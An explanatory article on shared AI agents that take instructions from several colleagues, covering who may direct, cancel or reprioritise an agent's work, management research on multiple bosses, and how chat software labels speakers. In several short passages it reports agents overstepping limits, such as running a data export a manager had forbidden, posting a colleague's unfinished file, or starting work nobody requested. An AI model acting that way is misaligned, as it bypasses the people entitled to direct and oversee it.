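# Conflicting instructions and assignment authority when one AI agent serves many colleagues

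## What can go wrong when several colleagues instruct the same agent?

A shared agent is an AI agent that takes instructions from several people in the same team or organization. It combines a large language model, which on its own only produces text, with software that lets the model call tools such as a database query, a file editor or an email account. The model reads each result and chooses the next step until the job ends or someone stops it, and a single job can take hours or days. During that time anyone in the team can write to the agent, and their instructions may contradict or cancel what a colleague asked for earlier. The agent, the people who configured it or the colleagues who disagree must then decide which instruction holds.

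Developers designed most assistants of this kind around one person. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, calls this the single-user assumption: information and authority both centre on one primary user. In a chat with one person, the agent rarely has to decide whom to follow. If she writes "shorter" and then "no, longer", it follows the later message, because she had the authority to send both. With a team, it helps to distinguish the requester, who sends a particular instruction, from a principal, a person on whose behalf the agent acts and whose instructions have authority in their own right. A colleague who only tells Ana's scheduling assistant when he is free is supplying information. He is not a principal, because the assistant still works for Ana.

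Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, put the difference in a formula. With one principal, the agent looks for the action a that has the highest value, u(a), for that person. With N principals it looks for the action that maximizes

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a)

Here Uᵢ(a) measures how well action a serves person i, and wᵢ is the weight given to that person's wishes. An explicit policy also rules out some actions, such as showing one person's private file to another. Choosing the weights is difficult. Yang and colleagues assume an outside party supplies them, which seems right, since it is rarely clear from the messages alone whose wishes should count for more. Where nobody has supplied a rule, they expect models to favor assertive wording or the role that appears most often.

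For many workplaces, this became a practical matter in 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced shared agents for teams. Claude Tag followed in June. It puts one instance of Anthropic's model Claude into a channel of the messaging service Slack for everyone there. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), the in-house version already produced 65% of the code from the company's product team. In August, Slack began to offer channels where a whole team can watch and steer a coding agent, according to Nuñez's *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (2026). In September, Holt's *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects* (2026) reported that ChatGPT was coming to Slack and Microsoft Teams.

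There is little field evidence about what happens when several colleagues instruct the same agent. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that more than 20 teams at one large technology company used over five months, and interviewed 17 of its users. One compared it to an intern, except that "there's nine people on the team telling them what they should be doing". The researchers connect the remark to overlapping chains of command. They did not count clashes, so the remark shows that someone felt the problem but is little evidence of how much harm it did. WorkOS's *Putting an agent in a shared thread makes it a colleague* (2026) describes a similar problem. The company runs more than 80 agents in Slack and attributes its hard problems to unwritten terms of employment, including whose requests an agent honors and who can override them. WorkOS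 sells an agent product meant to solve this, so its account should be read with some caution.

### Four kinds of clash

In an invented case, Ana asks the team's agent on Monday for a customer report by Friday. Ana is the task owner, the person answerable for the work. The agent replies that it will have the report ready and starts work. On Thursday it will need a fresh export from the customer database. On Wednesday morning Ben, from sales, tells the agent in the same channel to drop the report and prepare a demo for a prospect. That afternoon Chen, who runs the department, writes "stop all data exports". Chen doesn't mention the report and may not know it exists.

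Chen's order and Ana's request contradict each other in content, so no action satisfies both. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the contradiction is clear from the wording. A chief executive orders a halt to the development of new models, while an engineer asks the agent to continue it and to post progress updates on a personal blog. In Ana's case, the words "customer report" and "data exports" don't reveal the conflict, and the agent has to work out that the report depends on an export. An agent that reads each message by itself could accept both on Wednesday and discover the problem on Thursday.

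Ben's "drop the report" is a countermand, an attempt to revoke an instruction that someone has already given. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, argue that a countermand differs from a rival instruction. Once the agent has told a requester "will do", it owes that person something, and the question is who can let it off. They write a commitment as c = ⟨A, y, φ, α⟩, meaning that agent A owes person y (the "creditor") the action α once condition φ holds: say, to book a meeting room once the agenda is final. The people with "standing" to release the agent from c form the set

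St(c) = {y} ∪ {z : y named z to decide on c} ∪ {z : the operator's policy lets z release c}

The operator is the organization that runs the agent. Authority over the report belongs to Ana, anyone she has named to decide in her place, and anyone a company policy empowers. Ben has no such authority, however friendly or urgent his message. Whether Chen has it depends on company policy, because rank alone is not enough.

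A message can also sound like a cancellation without being one. In the room-booking case, a colleague might write "don't book it", or hint that nobody will need a room after all. According to Wei and colleagues, both have force only if the speaker has standing. "She told me she doesn't need it" is second-hand evidence of what the requester wants, so the agent should ask her. "The room is closed on Friday" is a claim of fact, which anyone may make and the agent should check. If the requester cancels and a bystander then writes "go ahead with it after all", that message has no more force than a bystander's cancellation would. The agent can err by dropping work on the word of someone without standing, or by carrying out work that the right person has already called off, which an agent that never drops anything will do after every valid cancellation.

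Suppose Ben had asked only for a demo by Friday. His request would neither contradict nor cancel Ana's, but the two might compete for the agent's time. An organization can run several copies of an agent at once, and Anthropic describes its own staff as delegating to many Claudes in parallel. But copies cost money, and someone has to read what they produce. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) mentions teams that cap how much work their agents do in a day so that people can engage with it properly. Ana and Ben may therefore end up competing for a budget or a reviewer's time instead, with much the same effect on Ana.

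The remaining kind of clash occurs when someone other than the task owner changes the scope. A colleague reads the thread on Tuesday and adds, "leave out the accounts we lost this year." No one has refused or cancelled anything, and the report is still due on Friday, but its content has changed and Ana will have to answer for it. This is probably the easiest clash to miss, because each message looks like ordinary help with a shared task. Anthropic lists it as an advantage of having an agent in a channel that anyone can pick up the conversation where the last person left off. This is convenient when a colleague is continuing Ana's work for her, but it causes a problem when the colleague has different work in mind, because the agent sees a similar follow-up message in either case.

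Real messages mix these kinds. Ben's original request both countermanded the report and asked for the agent's time, and the two parts deserve different answers. The agent could decline to drop the report and still put the demo in the queue. Chen's order contradicts Ana's instruction, and it may also change the scope of her report if a version without fresh data would be acceptable.

### Seeing data, using a tool, directing work

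Much of the confusion about who may tell an agent to do what comes from treating three rights as one: the right to see certain data, the right to use a certain tool, and the right to direct a piece of work. The first two are access permissions, which let a person read or change a system or file. The third is assignment authority, which lets a person give the agent work, reorder it, or cancel it.

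*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that permission to read a document does not necessarily include authority to share it, and that an agent may have a tool without being authorized to use it. Qadri and colleagues interviewed someone who had run into this problem. She had an unfinished poster in her team's folder and told her colleagues in the chat that it was coming along well. The agent, which could read the folder, then posted the link without breaking any technical restriction.

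Assignment authority needs its own check. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) describes a system for governing agents at work that keeps separate records of whether a sender may submit work, which running program currently holds a task, whether that task permits a given tool, and whether a human has approved a particular action. Someone can pass one of these checks and fail the next. A database administrator may be able to export every customer record but have no authority to assign work to the agent. If Ana owns the report, she may have that authority even though she cannot run the export herself.

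Assignment authority can be divided further. As a colleague in the channel, Ben may well have the right to give the agent new work, but that does not mean he can cancel Ana's work or move his own ahead of it. The difference is hard to see in a channel that accepts messages from everyone, because "prepare a demo" and "drop the report" arrive in the same place and look equally valid.

Chen's message raises the opposite question. It orders a stop to exports, and a head of department may be entitled to close off a tool without cancelling every task that relies on it. On this reading, the agent must not run the export but still owes Ana a report. It should tell her on Wednesday that it can't both obey the order and deliver the report.

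### Four ways to treat Ana, Ben and Chen

A precedence rule determines which of two conflicting instructions prevails. The table below shows what would happen in this case under three such rules, and what would happen if the agent paused work until people had answered. It is based on two assumptions: Ana and Ben have equal rank, and the demo runs on sample data and so needs no export.

| What the agent follows | Ana's report | Ben's demo | Data exports |
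|---|---|---|---|
| The last message | The agent drops it on Wednesday morning | Ready by Friday | Stop |
| The highest rank | Incomplete at best, for lack of Thursday's data | Depends on a tie-breaker between Ana and Ben | Stop |
| The task owner | Ready by Friday | Waits for spare capacity | Go on for the report, against Chen's order |
| Nobody until asked | On hold until Ana and Chen reply | On hold | On hold |

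One would expect a system built for one person to follow the last message, which is usually correct because it expresses that person's latest wish. In a shared channel, this habit makes the result depend on the order in which people type. Suppose Chen has just forbidden an export when Ana, who may not have seen the order, notices on Thursday that work has stopped and writes "please carry on with the report". The agent follows Ana's message because it is the latest, and runs the export. Current models do show versions of this behavior in tests.

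Following rank gives a steadier result, and the right one if Chen has discovered a data leak. But it doesn't help the agent choose between Ana and Ben. It also leads the agent to apply a short order literally, even though Chen may have been thinking of one outside supplier when writing "all". Rank is also a poor guide to who is involved in a piece of work. The agent that Qadri and colleagues studied tagged a vice president in 16 separate engineering bugs, as though seniority meant involvement in fixing them. Yang and colleagues score the models they test against a fixed ranking of people, but they call that ranking a parameter of the benchmark and advise against copying it in real use. They argue that authority should come from explicit policy about ownership, delegation and consent, because relying on seniority alone may reinforce existing imbalances of power.

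The case for the task owner is close to the one Wei and colleagues make for the creditor (Ana is both). In their set of fifteen situations, "last speaker wins" and "higher rank wins" each give at least one wrong answer, while their own rule gives none. Their rule also defines the right answers, though, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. They write that when no policy exists, whether a manager may cancel a subordinate's request has no single answer, and they leave those cases out of nearly all their scores. When their test includes a policy, it denies managers that power by default, so an agent that drops the work because a manager says so is wrong. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, an agent is wrong if it sides with the lower-ranked person. A model could follow the stated rules perfectly in both tests and behave in opposite ways, which suggests that the organization must decide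 whether managers can override subordinates, however capable the model is.

A crude ownership rule also goes too far. It protects Ana's report from Ben, but it would let the agent export customer data over the objection of the person who runs the department. Owning the report doesn't give Ana authority over the database. The rule works better if it covers only whether the report goes ahead and leaves the export decision to whoever controls the export tool.

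An agent can handle a conflict by referral, handing it back to the people involved or to someone with authority over them, or by arbitration, choosing between the requests itself. Referral is probably the safer option for the export, because nobody can call back a file once it has left the company, but it can cause delays. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) lists slow replies, and actions that may already be underway, among the things an agent must take into account when it decides whether to act, ask or wait. If Chen is travelling until Monday, an agent that halts everything on Wednesday gives Ben half of what he wanted, because there will be no report on Friday. The agent could instead hold only the export, continue with the parts of the report that need no new data, and ask one question each of Ana and Chen. Ana can say whether the report still stands, and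 Chen can say whether the stop was meant to cover it.

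## What is known about people who answer to more than one boss?

Early in the twentieth century, engineers proposed opposite answers to the question of whose orders an employee should follow. Psychologists began to measure the effects of conflicting demands in the 1960s, and economists modeled the problem formally in the 1980s. Some of this work applies well to a shared AI agent, but much of it is about how people feel in their jobs and is harder to apply.

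### One boss or eight

Henri Fayol, a French mining engineer who ran a large company, set out the best-known rule in a 1916 book and called it unity of command. HRM Guide's *Human Resource Management* quotes it: "For any action whatsoever, an employee should receive orders from one superior only." Fayol warned that breaking it undermines authority and puts discipline, order and stability at risk. He thought dual command made subordinates uncertain and hesitant and set their managers against each other.

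Read literally, Fayol's rule applies to each action separately. An employee could take orders from Ana about a report and from Ben about a demo, as long as only Ana gave orders about the report. Fayol probably meant something stricter, given how strongly he objected to dual command. But the literal version is more useful for a shared agent, and it is close to letting the task owner decide. Fayol argued from his experience as an executive. Sutherland and Canwell (2004), in *Key Concepts in Management*, note that many later theorists disagreed with him and that he could not have anticipated how organizations would change.

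The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor had already recommended nearly the opposite. In *Shop Management*, Taylor (1911) described the ordinary factory as the "military" type, in which each group of workmen took orders from a single gang boss. He wanted every manager to have as few functions as possible, ideally one, so he divided the gang boss's job among eight people, who all gave the workman orders and help directly.

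Three of the eight bosses were clerks who planned the work: one for its route through the shop, one for the instruction cards, and one for costs and times. Four more worked on the shop floor. The gang boss set up the job, the speed boss oversaw the pace of the machine, the inspector checked quality, and the repair boss handled maintenance. The eighth handled discipline for the whole shop, kept a record of each worker's strengths and faults, and advised on wages. Taylor also wanted him to act as a peacemaker.

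Taylor credited the four shop-floor bosses, and the speed boss most of all, with the greatest improvement in the shop. He invented the system and was promoting it, so his verdict is weak evidence that eight bosses are better than one. The design is still instructive because each workman has many bosses but only one for each subject. For example, only the speed boss decides how fast the lathe should run.

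Two bosses in charge of different subjects can still conflict over the same piece of metal. The inspector may want a slower cut for a smoother finish while the speed boss wants a faster one, and each has the authority to ask for it. Ana's report and Chen's order to stop all data exports conflict in the same way.

### Two managers and one employee

Many companies now use a milder form of Taylor's idea, the matrix organization, in which an employee reports to two managers. A software engineer might report to the head of engineering and to a project manager. The head of engineering, her functional manager, is responsible for technical standards and usually for her career, while the project manager is responsible for delivering one product. Companies accept this complication because they want specialists to stay together and learn from each other, but also want one person to be answerable for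 each product.

The two managers need a way to settle priorities, and the most common is to divide the decisions. The project manager decides what the engineer should deliver and by when, while the functional manager decides who does the work and to what standard. This is Taylor's division by subject again, and it has the same weakness. When the deadline is close, the project manager will want to skip a test that the functional manager insists on. Some companies settle such cases in advance by giving one side the final say. Project managers call the matrix "strong" when the project side prevails and "weak" when the functional side does.

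The managers could also divide the engineer's time, agreeing, for example, that she spends three days a week on the project and two on work for her department. This is easy to check, but it fails in a week when both managers have an emergency. A ranked list of projects, which the managers revise together at a regular meeting, works better when circumstances change. If they can't agree on the ranking, they take it to the person they both report to. Companies may also let both managers contribute to the engineer's annual review, so that she has a reason not to ignore either of them.

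Most of these devices are agreements the managers reach among themselves before the engineer has to choose. The shared review instead puts pressure on her and leaves the choice to her. All of them come from management practice, and their wide use by companies is not good evidence of how well they work.

### What conflicting demands do to employees

*Organizational Stress* (1964), by the psychologist Robert Kahn and colleagues, describes the problem from the employee's side. It treats a job as a set of expectations that other people send to whoever holds it. These "role senders" include bosses, colleagues and subordinates. Role conflict occurs when their demands are incompatible, and role ambiguity when the employee doesn't know what they expect. Kahn and colleagues used case studies and a national survey to trace the sources of these tensions. Among other questions, they asked employees whether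 they worried about satisfying "the conflicting demands of various people over you".

Having several bosses is only one source of role conflict. *Development of a Measure of Role Conflict* separates four types. The one that matches a shared agent's situation is "intersender" conflict, in which two people want incompatible things. A single boss who demands a report by Friday and forbids overtime creates "intrasender" conflict. The other two types are clashes between two roles, such as employee and parent, and between a role and the person's own values. A finding about role conflict in general may therefore have little to do with the number of bosses.

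The standard questionnaire mixes these types. Rizzo, House and Lirtzman (1970), in *Role Conflict and Ambiguity in Complex Organizations*, tested their questions on managers and found that conflict and ambiguity were separate. Eight of the scales' 14 statements measure conflict. One of the eight is about receiving incompatible requests from two or more people, according to *Role Stress*, a guide from QIC-WD, an American centre that studies the child welfare workforce. But in an adapted version that McGraw Hill's *Self Exercise* offers to students, agreeing with "I work on unnecessary things" also raises the conflict score, so someone with one disorganized boss could score high.

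Jackson and Schuler (1985) estimated in *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity* that about 85% of the research had used these scales. They pooled the correlations from 96 articles, giving larger samples more weight, and corrected for unreliable questionnaires and for samples whose scores varied too little. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The table gives some of their corrected averages.

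| Outcome | Correlation with role conflict | Correlation with role ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| General job satisfaction | −.48 | −.46 |
| Tension or anxiety | .43 | .47 |
| Commitment to the organization | −.36 | −.41 |
| Intention to leave | .34 | .29 |
| Performance, objective measures | .02 | −.10 |
| Performance, rated by others | −.11 | −.12 |
| Performance, rated by the employee | −.03 | −.37 |

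Employees who report more conflict are clearly less satisfied and more tense, but how well they do their work is almost unrelated to the conflict they report. Based on squared correlations, conflict shares about 23% of its variation with job satisfaction and about 1% with performance as rated by others. The figure for objective performance is especially uncertain because it comes from only three samples totaling 769 people.

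Later reviews with more data agree. Tubre and Collins (2000), in *Jackson and Schuler (1985) revisited*, found correlations with performance of −.07 for role conflict and −.21 for role ambiguity. The correlation for conflict was negligible regardless of the type of job or who did the rating. Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues (2008), in *A meta-analysis of work demand stressors and job performance*, combined 169 samples with 35,265 employees and also found ambiguity among the stressors most closely tied to poor performance. But they found that studies using the scales of Rizzo and colleagues reported weaker links with performance than studies using other scales, so the choice of questionnaire may partly explain the near-zero result for conflict.

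The largest review so far, by Gargi Sawhney, Mallory McCord and four colleagues, appeared in 2026 and covers 515 studies with nearly 788,000 participants. Perspectives on Leadership's *Not all workplace stress is created equal* summarizes its results. Of the three stressors compared (conflict, ambiguity and overload), conflict had the strongest link with burnout and with intending to quit. Ambiguity accounted for more than 80% of the explained variation in task performance and in helpful behavior beyond the job description, although the stressors explained only a small part of the total variation. Still, this is the third review to find that not knowing what others expect is more strongly linked to worse work than conflicting expectations are.

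None of this establishes cause and effect. Nearly all the studies in Jackson and Schuler's review surveyed employees only once, and the same people usually reported both the conflict and its supposed effects. An unhappy employee may describe everything about the job more harshly. Kahn and colleagues' tension questions also overlap with the conflict scale, which almost guarantees that the two will correlate. However, three studies that surveyed people twice supported the view that conflict comes before dissatisfaction.

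Jackson and Schuler also looked at what goes with less conflict, and these results are perhaps more useful for a team with a shared agent. Written rules and procedures correlate at −.49 with ambiguity but only at −.11 with conflict. Time in the job has essentially no correlation with conflict (.02), although long-serving employees report slightly less ambiguity. It makes sense that experience teaches people what their bosses want without making the bosses agree, and someone who knows both bosses well may see their disagreement more clearly.

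Employees who take part in decisions report less conflict (−.37), as do those whose managers show concern for them (−.42). The link is weaker for managers who mainly set tasks and structure (−.27). Jackson and Schuler suggest that a considerate manager gives employees a chance to raise and resolve a conflict, while a manager who issues instructions from above does not. Jackson's earlier field experiment with hospital nursing staff gives some support for the effect of participation. The link between participation and lower reported conflict was weak after three months and moderate after six.

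### Two bosses who each reward their own task

Economists ask instead what bosses will do when each tries to influence the same employee. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) studied the general form of this problem in *Common Agency*. They use the term common agency for situations in which one party's action affects several others, who typically disagree about what it should be. Their examples include a broker who sells for several manufacturers and a firm that pays taxes to both state and federal governments. They also mention matrix organizations, where a brand manager may answer to marketing and financial vice-presidents who each have some control over her pay.

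A small example, much simpler than their model, shows how two reasonable bosses can both lose. Suppose that the brand manager has ten hours left this week and can spend each of them in one of three ways:

- An hour on the advertising campaign is worth 3 points to marketing and nothing to finance.
- An hour on the budget forecast is worth 3 points to finance and nothing to marketing.
- An hour spent correcting the sales figures, which the campaign and the forecast both use, is worth 2 points to each.

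Each boss controls half of her bonus, and she spends five hours on whatever each of them rewards. The table lists the points for marketing first and for finance second.

| | Finance rewards the forecast | Finance rewards the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| **Marketing rewards the campaign** | 15, 15 | 25, 10 |
| **Marketing rewards the corrections** | 10, 25 | 20, 20 |

The marketing boss does better by rewarding the campaign, whatever finance does. If finance rewards the forecast, marketing gets 5 × 3 = 15 points by rewarding the campaign and only 5 × 2 = 10 by rewarding the corrections. If finance rewards the corrections, marketing gets 10 points from those five hours anyway, and can add 15 by rewarding the campaign or 10 by rewarding more corrections. The finance boss faces the same numbers and rewards the forecast, so each boss ends up with 15 points. If they had decided together, the brand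 manager would have spent all ten hours correcting the sales figures, and each boss would have had 20.

The brand manager followed both bosses and gave each exactly half of her time, so she did nothing wrong. The loss comes from work that is valuable to both bosses but that neither has a reason to reward alone.

Bernheim and Whinston allow much more flexible rewards. In their model, multiple principals each promise the agent a payment that depends on the result. They all see the result, but none of them sees what the agent did. The agent adds up the offers and chooses an action. The combined payments turn out to be the cheapest way of inducing whichever action the agent chooses, so any waste comes from the choice of action.

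One version of the model, in which the agent chooses only how hard to work, makes the problem easy to see. Let G be what all the principals together would gain from slightly more effort, at the payments already on offer. Let K be the expected cost of the higher payments that would bring that effort about. Principals who cooperate go on encouraging effort until G = K. Under some technical conditions, principals who act separately stop at

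G = J × K

With two principals, the agent stops when a little more effort would still bring in twice what it costs. Each principal weighs only a share of the benefit against the full cost of encouraging the agent. This is a free-rider problem, as in the example, but in the model the loss arises because the principals can't observe the agent's effort and the agent dislikes risk. If the agent is indifferent to risk, separate principals can do as well as cooperating ones.

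Bernheim and Whinston propose two remedies besides direct cooperation. The principals could all deal with an intermediary, who then makes a single offer to the agent, or an outsider could pay the principals in a way that aligns their interests. The first remedy works only if the principals have no direct dealings with the agent, and the second only if the outsider has none. A team that asks one person to collect all requests for its agent is using something like the intermediary. By the same logic, this arrangement will break down if colleagues can still write to the agent themselves, as they can in a shared channel.

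### What carries over to an AI agent

The best-supported findings about role conflict, its correlations with satisfaction, tension and intention to leave, are the least relevant here. They have no obvious counterpart in an AI agent, which has no career to protect and can't quit. But the agent's colleagues do have feelings and careers, so Fayol's warning that dual command sets managers against each other applies to Ana and Ben whether they are instructing a person or software.

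The tiny correlation between role conflict and performance among employees may not hold for agents, because employees may perform well by doing things that an agent can't easily do. Someone who reads Chen's "stop all data exports" may have heard about last week's problem with a supplier, or know that Chen tends to write "all" when he means "most". She can also ask Ana in the corridor how much the Friday deadline matters. The agent that Qadri and colleagues studied, which tagged a vice president in engineering bugs, evidently lacked this kind of knowledge. This explanation is a guess, because the studies of employees didn't measure how much of this knowledge people use, but it is a reason not to expect the same resilience from an agent.

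The measures also differ. A supervisor's rating covers months of work, so an employee who mishandles one conflict between instructions may still deserve a good rating. With an agent, people often care about the single case, such as whether it exported the customer data after someone with authority told it to stop.

The finding about ambiguity probably carries over better. Jackson and Schuler give two reasons why unclear or conflicting expectations might harm performance. One is motivation, which is hard to apply to an agent. The other is that employees who lack necessary information put their effort into the wrong things, which could happen to anything that acts on instructions. If so, telling the agent who owns each task should help even when nobody disagrees. The result for time in the job suggests a limit to this. An agent that remembered the channel perfectly would know exactly what Ana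 and Chen had each asked for, but the two requests would still be incompatible.

Running several copies of the agent removes some conflicts over the agent's time. In the brand manager's case, three copies could work on the campaign, the forecast and the sales figures at once. But if each boss can pay for only one copy for ten hours, the numbers in the table double. Both bosses direct their copies to their own tasks and get 30 points each, when they could have had 40. Copies don't help with contradictory orders and may make matters worse. If two copies follow different colleagues, one can run an export while the other refuses to run it, which a single person couldn't do.

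The common agency formula for effort doesn't apply directly to an AI agent, because nobody pays it a bonus and its attitude to risk is not what makes it work less. But its bosses still have reason to ask for their own tasks and leave the shared groundwork to someone else, so an agent that divides its time fairly among their requests will reproduce the result in the table without any bonus. It could do better if it noticed that the sales figures needed correcting and proposed doing so. Some AI researchers study a related problem, the multi-principal assistance game, in which an agent tries to work out what several people want and to serve them all.

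Written rules barely correlate with role conflict overall, but Jackson and Schuler report that they can protect secretaries and clerical workers by specifying whose demands are legitimate. Senior managers seem not to need this protection because they have the power to resist demands. An agent that accepts messages from a whole department is more like a clerk than a senior manager, which is a reason to write rules about who may direct it. For employees with strong professional norms, though, formal rules can increase conflict, because the profession and the employer may expect different things. An agent could face a similar conflict if its developer has trained it to handle conflicting instructions in one way and the company that uses it has written a rule requiring another.

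## How does a chat agent keep track of who said what?

An agent must know who sent each message to apply a rule about who may direct its work. In a team channel, it relies on software that collects the messages, adds the senders' names and passes everything to the model as text. Information can be lost at each step.

### From the channel to the model

When someone posts in Slack, the agent's software receives a record of the message. According to Slack's *A message was sent to a channel*, the record contains the sender's user ID (a code such as U123ABC456), the text, and a timestamp unique within the channel. For a reply in a thread, Slack adds the timestamp of the message that opened the thread. The software can use the ID to look up a display name, but the ID is more reliable because people can change their display names and two colleagues can use the same one.

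Bhagwat (2026), in *Building Multi-User, Multi-Channel Agents That Work Across Slack, Discord, and Telegram*, explains what happens next in Mastra, his company's toolkit for building agents. The software matches the Slack thread to its own record of the conversation. When someone first mentions the agent partway through a thread, the software fetches up to ten earlier messages and labels each with its author's name and a message ID. It puts them in one block of text before the new message, because some model providers reject two user messages in a row. It also attaches the new sender's username and tells the model whether the conversation is private or in a public channel. The software then posts the model's reply in the thread.

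Serialization means writing several people's messages into the single "user" slot that a model reads, and how it is done can influence whom the agent follows. OpenClaw, which runs agents in Slack, Telegram and other chat apps, puts earlier messages under a heading that marks them as "for context" and the newest under one that ends "respond to this". These headings help keep the agent from answering old messages again, but they also present the latest message as the one to act on. In Mastra, which user's stored notes the agent reads depends on who started the thread, so if Ben writes in a thread Ana started, the agent reads his message alongside its notes about Ana.

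### One exchange in three formats

Suppose Ana asks the agent for a customer report by Friday, Ben asks for a demo, and Chen then writes "cancel that". Yang and colleagues distinguish three formats in which a model could receive an exchange like this.

| Format | What the model receives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Single-user | One user message: "Please have the customer report ready by Friday. Can you prepare a demo? Cancel that." | The fact that three people wrote it |
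| Serialized | One user message, in which Ana says "please have the customer report ready by Friday", Ben says "can you prepare a demo?" and Chen says "cancel that" | Any evidence, apart from the text itself, of who wrote which part |
| Separate roles | Three messages, in slots reserved for Ana, Ben and Chen | What "that" refers to, and whether Chen may cancel it |

The single-user version reads as if one person had changed her mind. Serialization restores the names, but as ordinary text, so if Ben pastes in a sentence beginning "Chen says", it can look much like a label the software wrote. A separate slot for each user would remove that doubt, but the model interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested didn't offer one. Developers also train models mostly on conversations with a single user slot, so adding slots without retraining would probably help little.

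The style of the speaker label seems to matter less. Yang and colleagues marked speakers with "says", a colon or explicit tags, and the models protected confidential data about equally well with each. Following several people seems to be hard in itself, since the same models' success rate at scheduling meetings was 15 to 32 percentage points higher when one organizer spoke for everyone.

*Beyond Single-User Dialogue* (2025) found a similar effect in a simpler task, in which a model had to keep a running record of what a customer wanted, such as a train's destination and departure time. Adding remarks from a second person lowered every model's accuracy, by as much as 7.1% for train bookings. The remarks sometimes led the models to record the wrong value, and sometimes to fill in fields they should have left alone. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, but the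 2026 review of single-user assistants by Chen and colleagues still lists errors of this kind as an open problem. One approach it describes is to store each participant's identity and role permanently, so that the model doesn't have to infer them again from every prompt.

### Who is talking to whom, and about what

A message in a channel may be for the agent, for one colleague or for everyone. Most tests of whether models can tell the difference use recorded speech, and the results are poor. In *BEARING* (2026), the best models identified the addressee of 55–56% of utterances, while always answering "the group" would have been right 47.2% of the time. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) cites an earlier test on three-person conversations in which GPT-4o scored 80.9%, against 80.6% for always giving the most common answer. A typed channel should be easier because people can mention the agent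 by name, but they tend to stop once it has joined a thread. Claude Tag then reads every reply in the thread, whether or not the reply mentions it.

If Ben writes "let's leave out the accounts we lost" in that thread, he may be instructing the agent, making a suggestion to Ana, or thinking aloud. Slack records the message the same way in each case.

Chen's "cancel that" is ambiguous in a different way. The thread timestamp identifies the message that opened the thread, which is not necessarily the one Chen was answering. If both requests are in the same thread, the obvious guess is the later one, so the agent would cancel Ben's demo only because he asked second. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) argues for similar reasons that software can't flatten a group chat into one stream of messages, because people reply to particular messages, pursue several topics at once and revise what they said. Message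 IDs like Mastra's at least let the agent ask about a specific request.

An agent that needs to ask must also find the right person. *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) tests a related skill with a benchmark called PeopleJoin. It simulates organizations of 2 to 20 people, each played by a language model, and divides the necessary documents among them. One person gives the agent a task, and the agent can search brief, sometimes imprecise descriptions of the others and message them. The benchmark has 500 questions about tables of data and 200 tasks that require a written summary. In 22% of the questions, the agent has to follow a referral from one colleague to another, and in 25% it has to combine two halves of a table that different people hold. Another 9% have no answer anywhere in the organization.

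The best agent used GPT-4-turbo and scored 54.8 out of 100 on the questions, with about nine messages per task. On average it reached 89% of the people it needed, but only 61% of those it contacted were necessary. GPT-4o scored 48.7, and the smaller Phi-3-medium scored 24.4. Current models are far stronger, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. The measures are still useful because they show when an agent gets the right answer by messaging everyone. PeopleJoin doesn't cover conflicting instructions. Only the person who set the task has any authority, so an agent could get a perfect score without knowing whether Ben can cancel Ana's report.

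### When to stay silent

An agent that reads a whole channel also has to decide whether to write anything at all. Claude Tag used to leave this to a small classifier, which looked at each new message by itself and answered yes or no. According to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026), Claude now also considers the rest of the channel, its memory and any standing instructions. It then chooses one of four responses:

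- It replies in the channel if the answer is short, verifiable and new to the people there.
- It opens a thread if the message deserves longer work.
- It passes the message to a job already underway if the message adds to that job.
- It says nothing if nothing is called for.

Anthropic grades Claude's decisions about when to respond unprompted on criteria including how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is in it, and whether a person would be better suited to respond. It reports that Claude has become "roughly 30% better" at these decisions, but doesn't explain how it measured this.

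The published criteria cover whether a contribution would help, but not whose work it is. In Anthropic's example, one engineer posts a theory about a bug, another posts evidence for it, and Claude starts an investigation that neither asked for. This could save them time. But because nobody requested the investigation, if a third colleague tells Claude to drop it, it isn't obvious who should decide whether it continues.

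*ProACT* (2026) adds the condition that the agent should stay silent while the group is making progress or sorting out a problem itself. This would help in a dispute. If Ana and Ben are already discussing whose work comes first, the agent can wait for the result.

Models still often speak too early in group conversations. For *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 89 people hold 35 typed conversations in small groups. The participants then wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped, and marked where each one belonged. When 15 models saw the full transcript, they chose a turn that at least one participant considered ideal 57.8% of the time on average. When they had to decide live, that average fell to 19.0%, and 46.4% of their placements came too early for every participant. People who hadn't been in the conversations did slightly better live, with 23.7% on an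 ideal turn and 39.7% too early. The best model configuration chose an ideal turn 32.8% of the time live, more often than those people did.

The models' written reasoning helps to explain the haste. About 93% of their justifications cited only the message's relevance at that moment, and 0.14% discussed whether to wait for a better moment. The study used helpful facts, not instructions, but an agent with the same habit might act on Ben's "drop the report" before Ana has read it.

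### When timing decides

A message that arrives while the agent is working can be added to the current job, wait until that job finishes, or replace it. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* describes settings for all three. With "interrupt", the software aborts the current job and starts on the newest message.

The default setting, "steer", adds the new message to the job in progress. Suppose the agent plans to look up the accounts, run the export and draft a summary for Ana's report, and Ben writes during the first step. The software lets that step finish, skips the other two, and shows the model Ben's message before it chooses what to do next. The model can go back to the report, but Ben has interrupted it even if he only wrote "nice work". If the agent had launched all three steps together, the software would have let them finish, and an order from Chen to stop exports would have reached the model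 too late. OpenClaw also warns that asking the agent in ordinary words to stop doesn't confirm that the work has stopped. Its separate stop command does report the outcome.

Agents can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring a change to a request. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through. Even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions. Ignoring a change was always wrong in that test because one person sent every message, but an agent serving a team is sometimes right to do so.

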